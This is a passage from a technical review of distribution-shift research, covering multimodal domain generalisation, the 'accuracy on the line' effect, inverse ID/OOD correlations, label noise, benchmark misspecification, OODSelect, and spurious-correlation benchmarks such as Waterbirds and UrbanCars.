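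Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also question whether much improvement is possible on some of their datasets. Nothing guarantees that a network trained only on photographs can classify cartoons, and someone who needed a cartoon classifier could label a few cartoons. They recommend more realistic tasks, such as classifying medical images from different hospitals, and limit their negative finding to the methods and settings they tested.

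### Later comparisons

Later work has found gains from changing the model itself. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) tested diversity shift in tabular data by holding out a connected region for testing. They compared LightGBM, a popular method based on decision trees, with a model that adds up smooth curves for single variables and pairs of variables. Across 40 datasets, the smooth model lost less performance in the held-out regions. Assuming that the output changes smoothly helps fill such gaps, but would not by itself remove a misleading cue.

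In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked the question behind DomainBed about models that combine several kinds of input. They built MMDG-Bench from six datasets. Its tasks are recognising actions from video, sound and motion, diagnosing motor faults from vibration and sound, and judging sentiment from video, sound and text. They trained 7,402 networks and chose settings by training-domain validation. The table gives average accuracy on hidden domains after training on several others. The action recognition results are for models that use all three inputs.

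| Task | Plain training | Best other method | Training on the test domain itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in kitchens (EPIC-Kitchens) | 63.0% | 68.1% (SimMMDG) | 74.5% |
| Actions of people, animals and cartoon figures (HAC) | 67.9% | 71.4% (CMRF) | 91.7% |
| Motor faults (HUST) | 69.9% | 78.2% (MOOSA) | 99.9% |
| Sentiment | 65.6% | 66.6% (MOOSA) | 75.2% |

Dong and colleagues call the gains over plain training marginal and stress that no method is best everywhere. Their figures favour the newer methods more than this suggests. MOOSA, which also trains the network to predict one kind of input from another, beat plain training in all ten comparisons of this type, by 3.5 points on average. CMRF and JAT also beat it in all ten. No method beat plain training as consistently on DomainBed.

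Some of these gains may come from combining the inputs better, which could raise accuracy in familiar domains too. MBCD, for example, addresses a problem with weight averaging, which replaces a network's weights with their average over many training steps. Different inputs take different amounts of time to learn, which makes the average less useful, so MBCD adds training steps to balance the inputs and uses a running average of the network's weights as a teacher. It was the best method on EPIC-Kitchens with video and sound, 5.1 points above plain training, but the worst on motor faults, 0.8 points below it.

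## Does accuracy on familiar data predict accuracy under shift?

Developers who have no labelled data from a new domain usually choose the network with the highest accuracy on held-out data from familiar domains. This works only if networks that are more accurate on familiar data are also more accurate on the new data. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on a shifted test set. For many shifts, the points lay close to a rising straight line.

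### The probit transform

The fit is much closer when both axes use the probit transform, which replaces an accuracy p with Φ⁻¹(p). Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve) falls below z. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1, 97.7% becomes 2 and 99.9% becomes about 3, so the step from 84.1% to 97.7% is about as large as the step from 97.7% to 99.9%. A straight line through raw accuracies could hold only over a limited range because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, but the transformed values have no upper limit.

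The table shows how well a straight line fits the transformed accuracies. R² is the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a new test set collected in a similar way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes from another source | 949 | 0.991 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a new test set collected in a similar way | 219 | 0.996 |
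| FMoW satellite images | images from later years | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, pretrained networks | new cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, networks trained from scratch | new cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

Models usually lose accuracy under these shifts, but the size of the loss is predictable from their accuracy on familiar data. On CIFAR-10, the linear relationship between familiar and shifted accuracy stayed the same when the training settings, the training time or the amount of training data changed.

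Some shifts produced no such line. On the Camelyon17 tissue slides, models with 95% in-distribution accuracy had accuracies from about 50% to 95% at the new hospital. When Miller and colleagues added random noise to the CIFAR-10 test images, the R² of the linear fit was only 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the images, so that neighbouring pixels changed together as they do in photographs.

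### Does a rising line mean that shortcuts are rare?

Miller and colleagues concluded that improving ID performance reliably improves OOD performance where the linear trend holds, but left open whether this is the best way to improve it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that many researchers have taken the trend as evidence that harmful shortcuts are uncommon in practice. These researchers reason that relying on a shortcut raises a model's ID accuracy and lowers its OOD accuracy, so if shortcuts mattered, the line should slope down.

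An invented example shows a gap in this reasoning. Suppose that a model goes by the background on a share b of the images and by the animal's shape on the rest, where it is right with probability a. The background agrees with the label on 95% of ID images and 5% of OOD images, so

ID accuracy = 0.95b + a(1 − b)

OOD accuracy = 0.05b + a(1 − b)

If every model uses the background on 30% of the images (b = 30%) and a ranges from 60% to 90%, ID accuracy rises from 70.5% to 91.5% and OOD accuracy from 43.5% to 64.5%. The two rise together, yet the shortcut makes every model 27 points less accurate OOD than ID. If a is 80% for every model and b ranges from 0 to 50%, ID accuracy rises from 80% to 87.5% while OOD accuracy falls from 80% to 42.5%. Whether OOD accuracy rises or falls with ID accuracy therefore depends on how the models differ from each other. The two can rise together even when the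 models rely heavily on a shortcut, provided that they all rely on it to a similar degree.

Although accuracy on CIFAR-10.2 follows accuracy on CIFAR-10 along an almost perfect line, part of the drop between them seems to come from patterns that networks learn from the CIFAR-10 training images. Miller and colleagues tested networks trained on ImageNet, with no training on CIFAR-10, on both test sets. The gap in accuracy was smaller for these networks, but they still did worse on CIFAR-10.2, so the rest of the drop seems to come from harder test images.

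The theory that Miller and colleagues offer for the line also leaves room for shortcuts. They consider two classes whose examples form round clouds in a space with d dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance between the class averages by α and the spread of each cloud by γ, and also moves the class averages in a random direction. For any linear classifier trained without knowledge of that direction,

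Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy)

With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, an ID accuracy of 97.7% becomes an OOD accuracy of 91.9%. The approximation error shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to the classifier's weights and hardly affects its answers. But a shift that breaks a shortcut changes a feature the classifier uses, so it is not random in this sense. Miller and colleagues note that the relation can be highly non-linear if an adversary who knows the models chooses the direction.

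### Inverse patterns

In a large comparison of fine-tuned networks, Wenzel and colleagues (2022) found that out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy rose with in-distribution (ID) accuracy on only some datasets. On others, networks with equal ID accuracy differed widely in OOD accuracy, all networks failed on the OOD data, or there was no clear trend. They never observed OOD accuracy falling as ID accuracy rose. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, argue that such studies missed this pattern because they compared too narrow a range of models.

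They began with ten networks that the creators of WILDS had trained on Camelyon17 with different random seeds. They froze all but the last layer and retrained it for one to ten passes through the data, using ten seeds for each number of passes, which produced 1,000 classifiers. Among classifiers built on the same network, those with higher ID accuracy tended to have lower OOD accuracy, although the differences in ID accuracy were small.

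To cover a wider range, Teney and colleagues also trained last layers in sets of 24, penalizing any two that responded to the same features. In the results, OOD accuracy often rose with ID accuracy and then fell as ID accuracy kept rising. When they plotted only the ordinary classifiers trained for ten passes, with all ten networks on one chart, the downward trends disappeared and the points formed a vertical band, as in the study by Wenzel and colleagues.

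The penalty produces classifiers that nobody would normally train, so the clearest of these patterns shows what can happen with a network's features, not what usually happens. Teney and colleagues' experiments on five other datasets are more relevant to practice because they used only common training methods. They found inverse patterns of varying strength on four of the five. ID and OOD accuracy peaked at different points in training on Waterbirds and on a dataset of research papers whose test data come from a later period. The Waterbirds result is less surprising because the dataset's creators designed the test pictures to break the shortcut.

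Studies that choose models by ID accuracy, as DomainBed does under training-domain validation, cannot reveal whether these inverse patterns exist, because they discard any model that gives up some ID accuracy for better OOD accuracy. Teney and colleagues describe a benchmark whose creators tuned every method for ID accuracy, obtained 98–99% for all of them, and then reported no correlation between ID and OOD accuracy. Teney and colleagues also say it is difficult to estimate how common inverse patterns are.

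### Label noise

Wrong labels in the training data can make OOD accuracy fall as ID accuracy rises. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained small networks on versions of Colored MNIST with different shares of wrong labels, until the networks made no training errors. In the OOD test, all the labels were correct and the link between colour and label was weaker. ID and OOD accuracy rose together when few training labels were wrong, but moved in opposite directions when many were.

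The researchers repeated the test on FMoW satellite images with more than 400 pretrained networks. They used a version of the dataset in which Shi and colleagues had linked region to label, and they changed labels at random with probability 0.5.

| Training labels | Do the networks fit every training label? | Relation between ID and OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| without added noise | yes | positive |
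| with noise | yes | negative |
| with noise | no, because of early stopping, stronger regularisation or a narrower network | positive, but weaker than without noise |

The link between region and label did not reverse the line on its own, and further experiments suggested that the noise alone would not either.

The explanation resembles the earlier one for how networks memorise exceptions to a shortcut. A model can fit a wrong label only by using details that have nothing to do with the class, which Sanyal and colleagues call nuisance features. Each weight on such a feature may be small, but a shift that changes many of these features at once can outweigh the intended ones. Their theorem is about a linear classifier that puts weights of size τ to M on k nuisance features. The shift moves these features against the weights by γ on average, with random variation σ. If C is the highest score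 of any example that the classifier labels positive, and C is at most τγk, then the shift flips the answer on such an example with a probability of at least

1 − exp(−Γ), where Γ = k × (τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²)

If τ = M = 0.1, γ = 0.5, and σ = C = 1, the bound is 34% for 30 nuisance features and above 99.9% for 100.

Collecting more data does not necessarily help, because the number of wrong labels grows with the dataset. In simulations with a linear model, larger training sets always raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy when some labels were wrong. But the satellite experiment is an extreme case, because few datasets have nearly that many wrong labels and its link between region and label was artificial.

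### When can a shift reveal a shortcut?

A test set can differ from the training data in many ways without making a shortcut harmful. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derived necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal a model's reliance on spurious features. They call a benchmark misspecified if it is meant to test for such reliance but its shift does not meet the conditions. In the plainer terms of Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article about the research, models that use every correlation in the training data still do well on a misspecified benchmark. A shift that reveals the shortcut does the opposite:

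OOD accuracy using all features < OOD accuracy using only the intended features

In an earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024) write that this can happen when the correlation between the label and the non-causal features is reversed in the OOD data, or when its signal is sufficiently weak relative to the noise.

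A small example shows how weak is weak enough. Let the label be +1 or −1. In training, the intended feature and the shortcut each equal the label plus independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, so the best classifier adds the two and answers with the sign of the total. In the OOD data, the intended feature behaves as before, but the shortcut equals m times the label plus noise with a standard deviation of s. The accuracies are then

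using both features: Φ((1 + m) / √(1 + s²))

using only the intended feature: Φ(1) = 84.1%

The shift therefore reveals the shortcut if 1 + m < √(1 + s²).

| Shortcut in the OOD data | m | s | Both features | Intended feature only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| as in training | 1 | 1 | 92.1% | 84.1% |
| somewhat weaker | 0.7 | 1 | 88.5% | 84.1% |
| unrelated to the label | 0 | 1 | 76.0% | 84.1% |
| much noisier | 1 | 3 | 73.6% | 84.1% |
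| reversed | −1 | 1 | 50.0% | 84.1% |

When the shortcut is somewhat weaker, accuracy drops by 3.6 points, but a model that ignored the shortcut would do even worse. Models that use the shortcut would therefore score higher on a benchmark with this shift, even though their drop in accuracy would look like a failure to generalise. If the noise is unchanged, the shortcut becomes harmful once m falls below 0.41, so the correlation does not have to reverse.

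Salaudeen and colleagues also prove that accuracy on the line disappears when their conditions hold, so they looked for the line in leading OOD datasets, which Stanford HAI reports came from DomainBed and WILDS. Most still showed the line, and the researchers concluded that those datasets are misspecified for testing robustness to shortcuts. This could also explain why plain training did so well on the two suites. If most of their shifts leave the shortcuts useful, removing shortcuts does little to improve accuracy.

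Only a few datasets passed. CivilComments seems to be one of them, since Stanford HAI names it as a text dataset where the framework revealed a problem with spurious correlations. Earlier results imply that two artificial datasets also meet the inequality. Networks trained on data without the shortcut did much better than networks trained on the usual data, both in the 10% domain of Colored MNIST and on the worst group of Waterbirds. For new benchmarks, Salaudeen and colleagues recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change a correlation in the world.

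The absence of a line does not prove that a dataset passes. On Camelyon17, equally accurate models could differ at the new hospital simply because the training data did not determine how they should treat unfamiliar slides. A rising line is not conclusive either, because it depends on which models the researchers compare, as in the invented example with backgrounds. Whether a benchmark is misspecified also depends on its purpose. A hospital that wants to predict a model's accuracy on next year's scans needs a test with a realistic shift, whether or not that shift breaks a shortcut.

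### OODSelect

A dataset can have a rising line overall and still contain many images on which the line falls. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues developed a method called OODSelect to search for them. It has five steps:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the ID data, and divide the models at random into three sets, with 60% for selecting images, 20% for tuning the search and 20% for the final test.
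2. Record each model's ID accuracy on the probit scale, and whether it classifies each OOD image correctly.
3. Fix the number of images to select, S, and give every OOD image a weight between 0 and 1.
4. Adjust the weights by gradient descent to make the correlation between ID accuracy and accuracy on the weighted images as low as possible, with a penalty if the weights do not add up to S.
5. Keep the selected images, and calculate the correlation again for the models set aside for the final test.

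The quantity that the search minimises is

corr(ID accuracy, accuracy on the selected images) + λ × (S − Σ weights)²

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers repeat the search for different values of S and look for the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

They trained 1,800 models on four public collections of chest X-rays to tell scans with an abnormal finding from scans without one, and tested them on 71,433 scans from another institution. Across the models, the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.86 on all the scans but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. In Terra Incognita, where the OOD photographs come from a camera site absent from training, the correlation was 0.89 on all 6,122 photographs and −0.77 on a subset of 1,000. The search tended to select pictures of partly hidden animals and infrared pictures, and to leave out photographs that resembled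 the training data, such as one of a bobcat in the centre of the frame in daylight.

The next table uses the detailed results from the paper's appendix, which gives a weaker correlation of −0.46 for the 55,000 scans and −0.83 for a subset of 50,000. The last column shows the rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the models, so a few unusual models affect it less.

| OOD data | Images or comments | Correlation, all | Largest inverse subset | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
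|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| VLCS | 2,656 | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
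| PACS | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 |

Salaudeen and colleagues say their conclusions also hold with rank correlation. That is true for most of these subsets, but not for PACS or hospital 5, where the rank correlation is positive. The PACS result is weak by either measure, since its correlation of −0.30 has a standard error of 0.17.

The 0.80 for hospital 5 also contrasts with the results of Miller and colleagues, who found no clear line on Camelyon17, and of Teney and colleagues, who found falling lines there. Differences in the models and data splits could explain this. A set of models that ranges from very poor to very good will tend to have a positive correlation overall, even if the relation is flat or falling among the good ones.

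### Can an optimiser always find such a subset?

A search through tens of thousands of images can easily find some that the weaker models got right and the stronger ones got wrong by chance. The final test on separate models addresses this objection, because a negative correlation that came only from the chance errors of particular models should have vanished on new ones. The correlation persisted on most datasets. On the chest X-rays, it also persisted when the test models came from different architecture families, such as vision transformers instead of ResNets, although its strength changed. The poor result on PACS, where the search used 2,804 models, is further evidence that subsets with a negative correlation do not always exist.

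In another control, random subsets of at least 5,000 chest X-rays had correlations of about 0.85, so taking a smaller sample does not by itself reverse the relation. Selecting the images that models misclassified most often usually gave correlations near zero. The researchers conclude that OODSelect does not merely find images that are difficult or mislabeled.

The control for difficulty is weaker than it seems. For small subsets of the most misclassified X-rays, the reported correlation is exactly zero, probably because every model gets them all wrong, so there is no variation to correlate. Larger subsets showed a negative correlation, down to −0.44 for 7,500 scans. OODSelect reached −0.98 with the same number of scans, so difficulty can explain only part of its result.

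Wrong labels could also produce an inverse subset that persists on new models. In a task with two classes, a model that predicts the true class with probability p scores 1 − p on mislabelled images, so better models do worse on them. Weak models match many of the wrong labels by accident, so these images need not be among the most misclassified. The chest X-ray collections also follow different annotation guidelines, so a model that has learned one hospital's conventions well could match another hospital's labels less often.

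Results from vision-language models not trained on the task count against the explanation that most of the selected images had wrong labels. If that were so, better vision-language models should have done worse on those images too. Instead, their accuracy on the selected subsets rose with their accuracy on the ID data, with correlations of at least 0.62 on every dataset tested. This argument is strongest for everyday photographs, where such models are reasonably accurate. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against treating the result as evidence that these models are robust, because neither set of images is clearly ID or OOD for them.

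The size of a subset can also exaggerate the number of images on which better models do worse. Suppose that a weaker and a stronger model classify 100 OOD images, with these numbers of correct answers:

| Images | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| 60 on which the models do equally well | 45 | 45 |
| 20 on which the stronger model does worse | 12 | 8 |
| 20 on which the stronger model does better | 8 | 18 |
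| All 100 | 65 | 71 |
| The first 80 | 57 | 53 |

The first 80 images form an inverse subset, even though the stronger model does worse on only 20 of them. So the chest X-ray result does not mean that better models fail more often on 77% of the scans. A correlation also does not measure how much accuracy is lost, because it can be close to −1 even if the best and worst models differ by only a point or two.

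The search selects images using models' answers to them, and the researchers then calculate the correlation on those same images. The controls use new models but no new images, so the results do not establish that a recognisable kind of image causes the pattern. The selected X-rays differed from the full set in patients' sex and race, the presence of support devices, and a category of pleural conditions that covered 68% of the selected scans and 61% of all scans. With samples this large, even small differences are statistically significant, and any of them could be a side effect of the selection. For the photographs, the researchers asked language and vision-language models to describe how the selected images differed from the rest. The answers included "frost" and "motion blur", but the researchers found the method inconsistent.

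Researchers could test a suspected cue by changing it in the selected images, or by collecting new images of the same kind and checking whether the inverse relation returns. They could also run the same search on held-out in-distribution images to see how large a subset with an inverse relation can be without any shift.

Salaudeen and colleagues released their subsets and recommend using the large ones as standalone test sets. A high score on one can mislead, because the search selected images that favour models with low ID accuracy. On VLCS, for example, models with relatively low ID accuracy did better on the selected images than on the full OOD set. A method could therefore score higher on the subset just by being less accurate elsewhere, and only its accuracy on the full OOD set would show this.

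## Can the group benchmarks' rankings be trusted?

Researchers use Waterbirds, CelebA and similar datasets to decide which training methods to recommend, so methods should rank in roughly the same order on each dataset. The rankings often differ in the results that Yang and colleagues published with SubpopBench. Bell and colleagues used those results to calculate the correlation between methods' worst-group accuracies on different datasets. It was mildly positive for Waterbirds and CelebA, but negative for Waterbirds and NICO++. Deep feature reweighting, which retrains only the last layer, came first on Waterbirds and second to last on NICO++. Scores had a standard deviation of about 6 points on both datasets, so the disagreement can't be explained by methods all scoring about the same on one of them.

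First place can also change between studies of the same dataset. Bell and colleagues reran the methods under the SubpopBench protocol, trying 16 random combinations of settings per method and running the best combination three times. This time LISA, which trains on blends of selected pairs of examples, came first on Waterbirds with 87.0%. Group reweighting, group resampling and group DRO were all within 2.2 points of it.

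### Three tests of a benchmark

Bell and colleagues propose three conditions for a valid benchmark of methods against shortcuts:

- Plain training must fail, so its accuracy should vary between groups.
- Methods must differ in their worst-group accuracy.
- Benchmarks that pose a similar problem must rank methods similarly.

To define "similar", they measure how much of a task's difficulty comes from the spurious correlation. They train the same network twice, once in the plain way and once with each example weighted in inverse proportion to the size of its group. They then compare the probabilities that the two networks give to the correct labels in the worst test group:

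K = log [P(correct labels | reweighted network) / P(correct labels | plain network)]

If the reweighted network gives an image's correct label a probability of 80% and the plain network gives it 20%, K for that image is ln 4, or about 1.4. A K near zero means discouraging the shortcut makes little difference, and a negative K means the plain network does better.

K responds to changes in the images that counting labels and backgrounds would not detect. On Waterbirds, it fell when the researchers added noise to the backgrounds, which made the shortcut harder to use, and rose when they added noise to the birds. They also built Citybirds, which replaces the land and water scenes with rural and urban ones, and found that it had the same K as Waterbirds.

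The table gives their judgments, based on their own runs. The spread is the standard deviation, in percentage points, of the group accuracies under plain training.

| Dataset | K | Spread between groups | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | meets all three conditions |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | meets all three conditions |
| ImageNetBG (nine broad ImageNet classes) | −0.01 | 0.7 | meets none |
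| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.8 | fails only on agreement with similar benchmarks |
| NICO++ | −0.47 | 11.1 | treated as valid |

The low K of NICO++ helps explain why its ranking of methods differs from that of Waterbirds. Spurious correlation is not the main difficulty in NICO++, and some of its groups have no training examples. The two rankings can therefore be negatively correlated without either being wrong, since a method can do well on one problem and badly on the other.

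The agreement test is the least reliable of the three. It checks whether a benchmark's ranking is more like those of benchmarks with a similar K than those of benchmarks with a different K. Waterbirds and Citybirds share the highest score, but they are near copies of each other, which makes it easier for both to pass. MultiNLI's K was measured with BERT and the image datasets' K with ResNet-50, and Bell and colleagues warn against comparing K across the two networks. The evidence against MultiNLI is therefore weaker than the evidence against ImageNetBG, where no group does much worse than the others under plain training. Bell and colleagues object only to using MultiNLI as a shortcut benchmark, which was not its original purpose.

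Unequal group accuracies alone do not show that a benchmark tests for shortcuts. Bell and colleagues built a control dataset of animals and plants from Asia and Europe. A simple classifier could not identify the continent from a pretrained network's features, yet plain training still produced a 6.5-point accuracy spread between groups. The dataset passed every test except agreement.

### Mislabelled birds

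Waterbirds passes all three tests, but some of its landbirds are mislabeled as waterbirds. *MaskTune* (2022) attributes these errors to similar species names. A related dataset in *Learning Stable Classifiers by Transferring Unstable Features* (2021) suggests how they could arise. Its 36 "seabirds" include the Western Meadowlark, the Western Wood-Pewee and the Eastern Towhee, which are all landbirds. All three names contain the letters "tern", so a text search for terns would have matched them.

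The source collection, CUB, has about 59 pictures of each species. If Waterbirds mislabels the same three species, they make up roughly 6% of its waterbirds. When one of these birds appears on land, both the bird and the background suggest "landbird", but the picture is labelled as a waterbird on land, usually the worst group. On this estimate, a network that recognised every bird correctly would score only about 94% on that group. A network could score higher by learning to call a meadowlark a waterbird, because the training pictures contain the same error. The leading methods score 92–93%, so the differences between them are smaller than the estimated share of wrong labels.

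*Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020) reports that about 4% of CUB's species labels are wrong. These errors matter less for Waterbirds, since confusing one gull species with another does not change the class.

*MaskTune* corrected the mislabelled species and removed pictures whose background photograph already contained another bird. On the corrected data, plain training reached a worst-group accuracy of 80.8%, which the paper contrasts with the 60% that Sagawa and colleagues had published. The difference cannot all be attributed to the corrections, because the two figures come from separate studies with different settings. Idrissi and colleagues reached 85.5% on the uncorrected data with well-tuned plain training. Measuring the effect of the errors would require training with the same settings on both versions of the data.

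### Several shortcuts at once

Waterbirds has one intended shortcut, but ordinary photographs can contain many. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset with two. Each picture shows a car in front of a background, with another object to its right. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The background and the object each match the car in 95% of training pictures, independently of each other. An urban car therefore usually stands in an alley beside something like a fire hydrant. Both cues are misleading in only about 20 of the 8,000 training pictures (0.25%).

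The table shows accuracy for plain training and for two methods that use group labels. The accuracies are calculated from the gaps Li and colleagues report. "Usual mixture" weights each group by its share of the training data.

| Method | Labels used in training | Usual mixture | Only background misleading | Only object misleading | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | none | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
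| Group DRO | both cues | 91.6% | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |
| Group DRO | background | 96.0% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
| Group DRO | object | 95.7% | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
| Group subsampling | background | 92.6% | 93.9% | 56.2% | 56.8% |
| Group subsampling | object | 93.1% | 32.9% | 95.6% | 30.7% |

When given labels for only one cue, both methods made the network more vulnerable to the other cue. Group DRO with background labels lowered accuracy on pictures with a misleading object by 17 points. Li and colleagues compare this to the arcade game Whac-A-Mole, in which hitting one mole makes another pop up.

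Methods that infer the groups had the same problem. Just Train Twice depends on the mistakes of a briefly trained network, and the kind of mistakes it makes changes quickly during training. After one pass through the data, the plain network's answers matched the background in 82.6% of validation pictures and the object in 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. Stopping after one pass reduced reliance on the background and increased reliance on the object, while stopping after two did the reverse.

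*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) explains the effect with a linear model that adds up a weighted vote from each feature. For logistic regression with unlimited data, the weight of a vote is ln[p/(1 − p)], where p is the share of training examples in which the feature agrees with the label. Suppose the intended feature agrees with the label 88% of the time, the background 98% and the object 95%. Their votes then have weights of about 2, 4 and 3. The network is right if the total is positive. Randomising the background in training removes its vote.

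| Test pictures | Total before the fix | Total after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Both cues helpful | 2 + 4 + 3 = 9 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| Only background misleading | 2 − 4 + 3 = 1 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| Only object misleading | 2 + 4 − 3 = 3 | 2 − 3 = −1 |
| Both cues misleading | 2 − 4 − 3 = −5 | 2 − 3 = −1 |

Pictures with a misleading object had been classified correctly because the background outweighed the object, and they are now misclassified. The lowest total still rises, from −5 to −1. Alavi proves that the lowest total never falls in the model, so fixing one more shortcut never lowers worst-group accuracy over all combinations of cues, though it can lower accuracy for particular groups.

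Alavi tested the prediction on bird photographs with two shortcuts, the background and a watermark. Training on randomly swapped backgrounds raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but accuracy on pictures where only the watermark was misleading fell from 97.3% to 93.5%. Fixing both shortcuts raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

### Shortcuts that nobody labelled

A researcher who had recorded only the backgrounds in UrbanCars would not see this side effect in the worst-group score. If misleading and helpful objects were equally common in the test set, group DRO with background labels would appear to raise accuracy on misleading backgrounds from about 55% to 66%.

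Shortcuts can go unnoticed even in heavily used data. Li and colleagues found that many of the "carton" pictures in ImageNet's training set have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle. None of the carton pictures in the validation set do, so the usual test could not show that networks had learned to associate the watermark with cartons. When they put a similar watermark on every validation picture, a standard ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. Retraining the last layer on pictures with altered textures reduced reliance on texture but slightly increased reliance on the watermark.

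No method can find every such shortcut from the training data alone. Alavi cites a proof by Lin and colleagues (2022) that two causal explanations can account for the same training data yet imply that different features will remain reliable. Group labels, domain labels or knowledge of which edits leave the correct answer unchanged can provide the missing information, but only about the cues they cover. In another of Alavi's experiments, photographs of cats and dogs carried eight artificial shortcuts. Fixing four of them lowered accuracy by 42 points on pictures in which only cues from the other four were misleading.

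### Two validation images per group

Validation sets in the standard benchmarks contain far more minority examples than a small medical project would have. Delzer and Bender therefore gave each method only 800 training images and 200 validation images. In the symmetric version of each dataset, the spurious attribute matched the label 98% of the time, which left 8 training images and 2 validation images in each of the two minority groups. An asymmetric version had one minority group of the same size. The test sets were much larger, and most had groups of equal size. The one exception to this design was a small dataset of ovarian follicles, which kept its natural proportions.

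The settings were chosen by average group accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on four groups. In a group with two validation images, one more correct answer raises this mean by 12.5 points. In a majority group of 98 images, it raises the mean by about a quarter of a point. Suppose one model is right on 80% of a minority group and another on 60%. On two random images from that group, the better model would score higher only 46% of the time. The two would tie 39% of the time, and the worse model would score higher 15% of the time.

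The table gives average group accuracy on test data for some of the datasets. The methods in the middle columns used correct group labels.

| Dataset and version | Plain training | Last-layer retraining | Group DRO | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial squares, symmetric | 51.1% | 52.1% | 61.3% | 94.5% |
| CelebA hair colour, symmetric | 72.7% | 73.1% | 73.0% | 79.1% |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3% | 63.2% | 72.6% | 78.7% |
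| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4% | 81.8% | 81.0% | 75.4% |
| Ovarian follicles | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.2% | 83.9% |

On symmetric CelebA, last-layer retraining and group DRO hardly improved on plain training, although both raise worst-group accuracy by about 40 points on the full dataset. There are several possible reasons: the validation sets were small, last-layer retraining had only 32 images on every dataset except the follicles, group DRO started from an already trained network, and none of the networks had any pretraining.

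Delzer and Bender found more direct evidence that selection is unreliable when they replaced the correct group labels with ones inferred from heatmaps. The results were usually worse, as expected, but on the symmetric squares, group DRO improved from 61.3% to 64.2%. They attribute such reversals mainly to the validation set having only two images per minority group.

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) had the highest average group accuracy in six of the nine cases. It edits images until the network changes its answer, uses a teacher to check whether the correct answer has changed too, and adds the images whose correct answer has not changed to the training data. CFKD needs no group labels, but its teacher was a network trained on data without the spurious correlation, standing in for a human expert. The other methods had no comparable source of information. Bender also co-invented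 CFKD, so a comparison by an independent group would be useful.

### Question-answering tests that miss known shortcuts

When there are no group labels, researchers often test a model on another dataset for the same task and treat a high score as evidence of robustness. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption for models that answer a question by selecting words from a passage. They ranked ten models trained on the SQuAD dataset by their accuracy on five other datasets.

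They also ranked the models by their reliance on five known shortcuts, such as choosing words close to those in the question, or answering a "who" question with the first person mentioned. For each shortcut, they split SQuAD's validation questions into those it could solve and those it could not, then measured the relative drop in accuracy from the first set to the second.

The table compares the accuracy rankings with the average ranking by shortcut reliance, using Kendall's τ. A τ of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and a τ of 0 means they agree on the order of about half the pairs of models.

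| Test data | τ with the shortcut ranking |
|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 |
| NewsQA | 0.75 |
| SQuAD itself (in-distribution) | 0.70 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 |

Three of the outside datasets predicted shortcut reliance slightly better than the ordinary SQuAD test did, and two were much worse. Even a dataset with a high τ may not rank the least reliant model first. A T5 model ranked first on both NewsQA and NaturalQuestions, but its accuracy dropped by an average of 4.65% when shortcuts did not apply, compared with 3.61% for the least reliant model.

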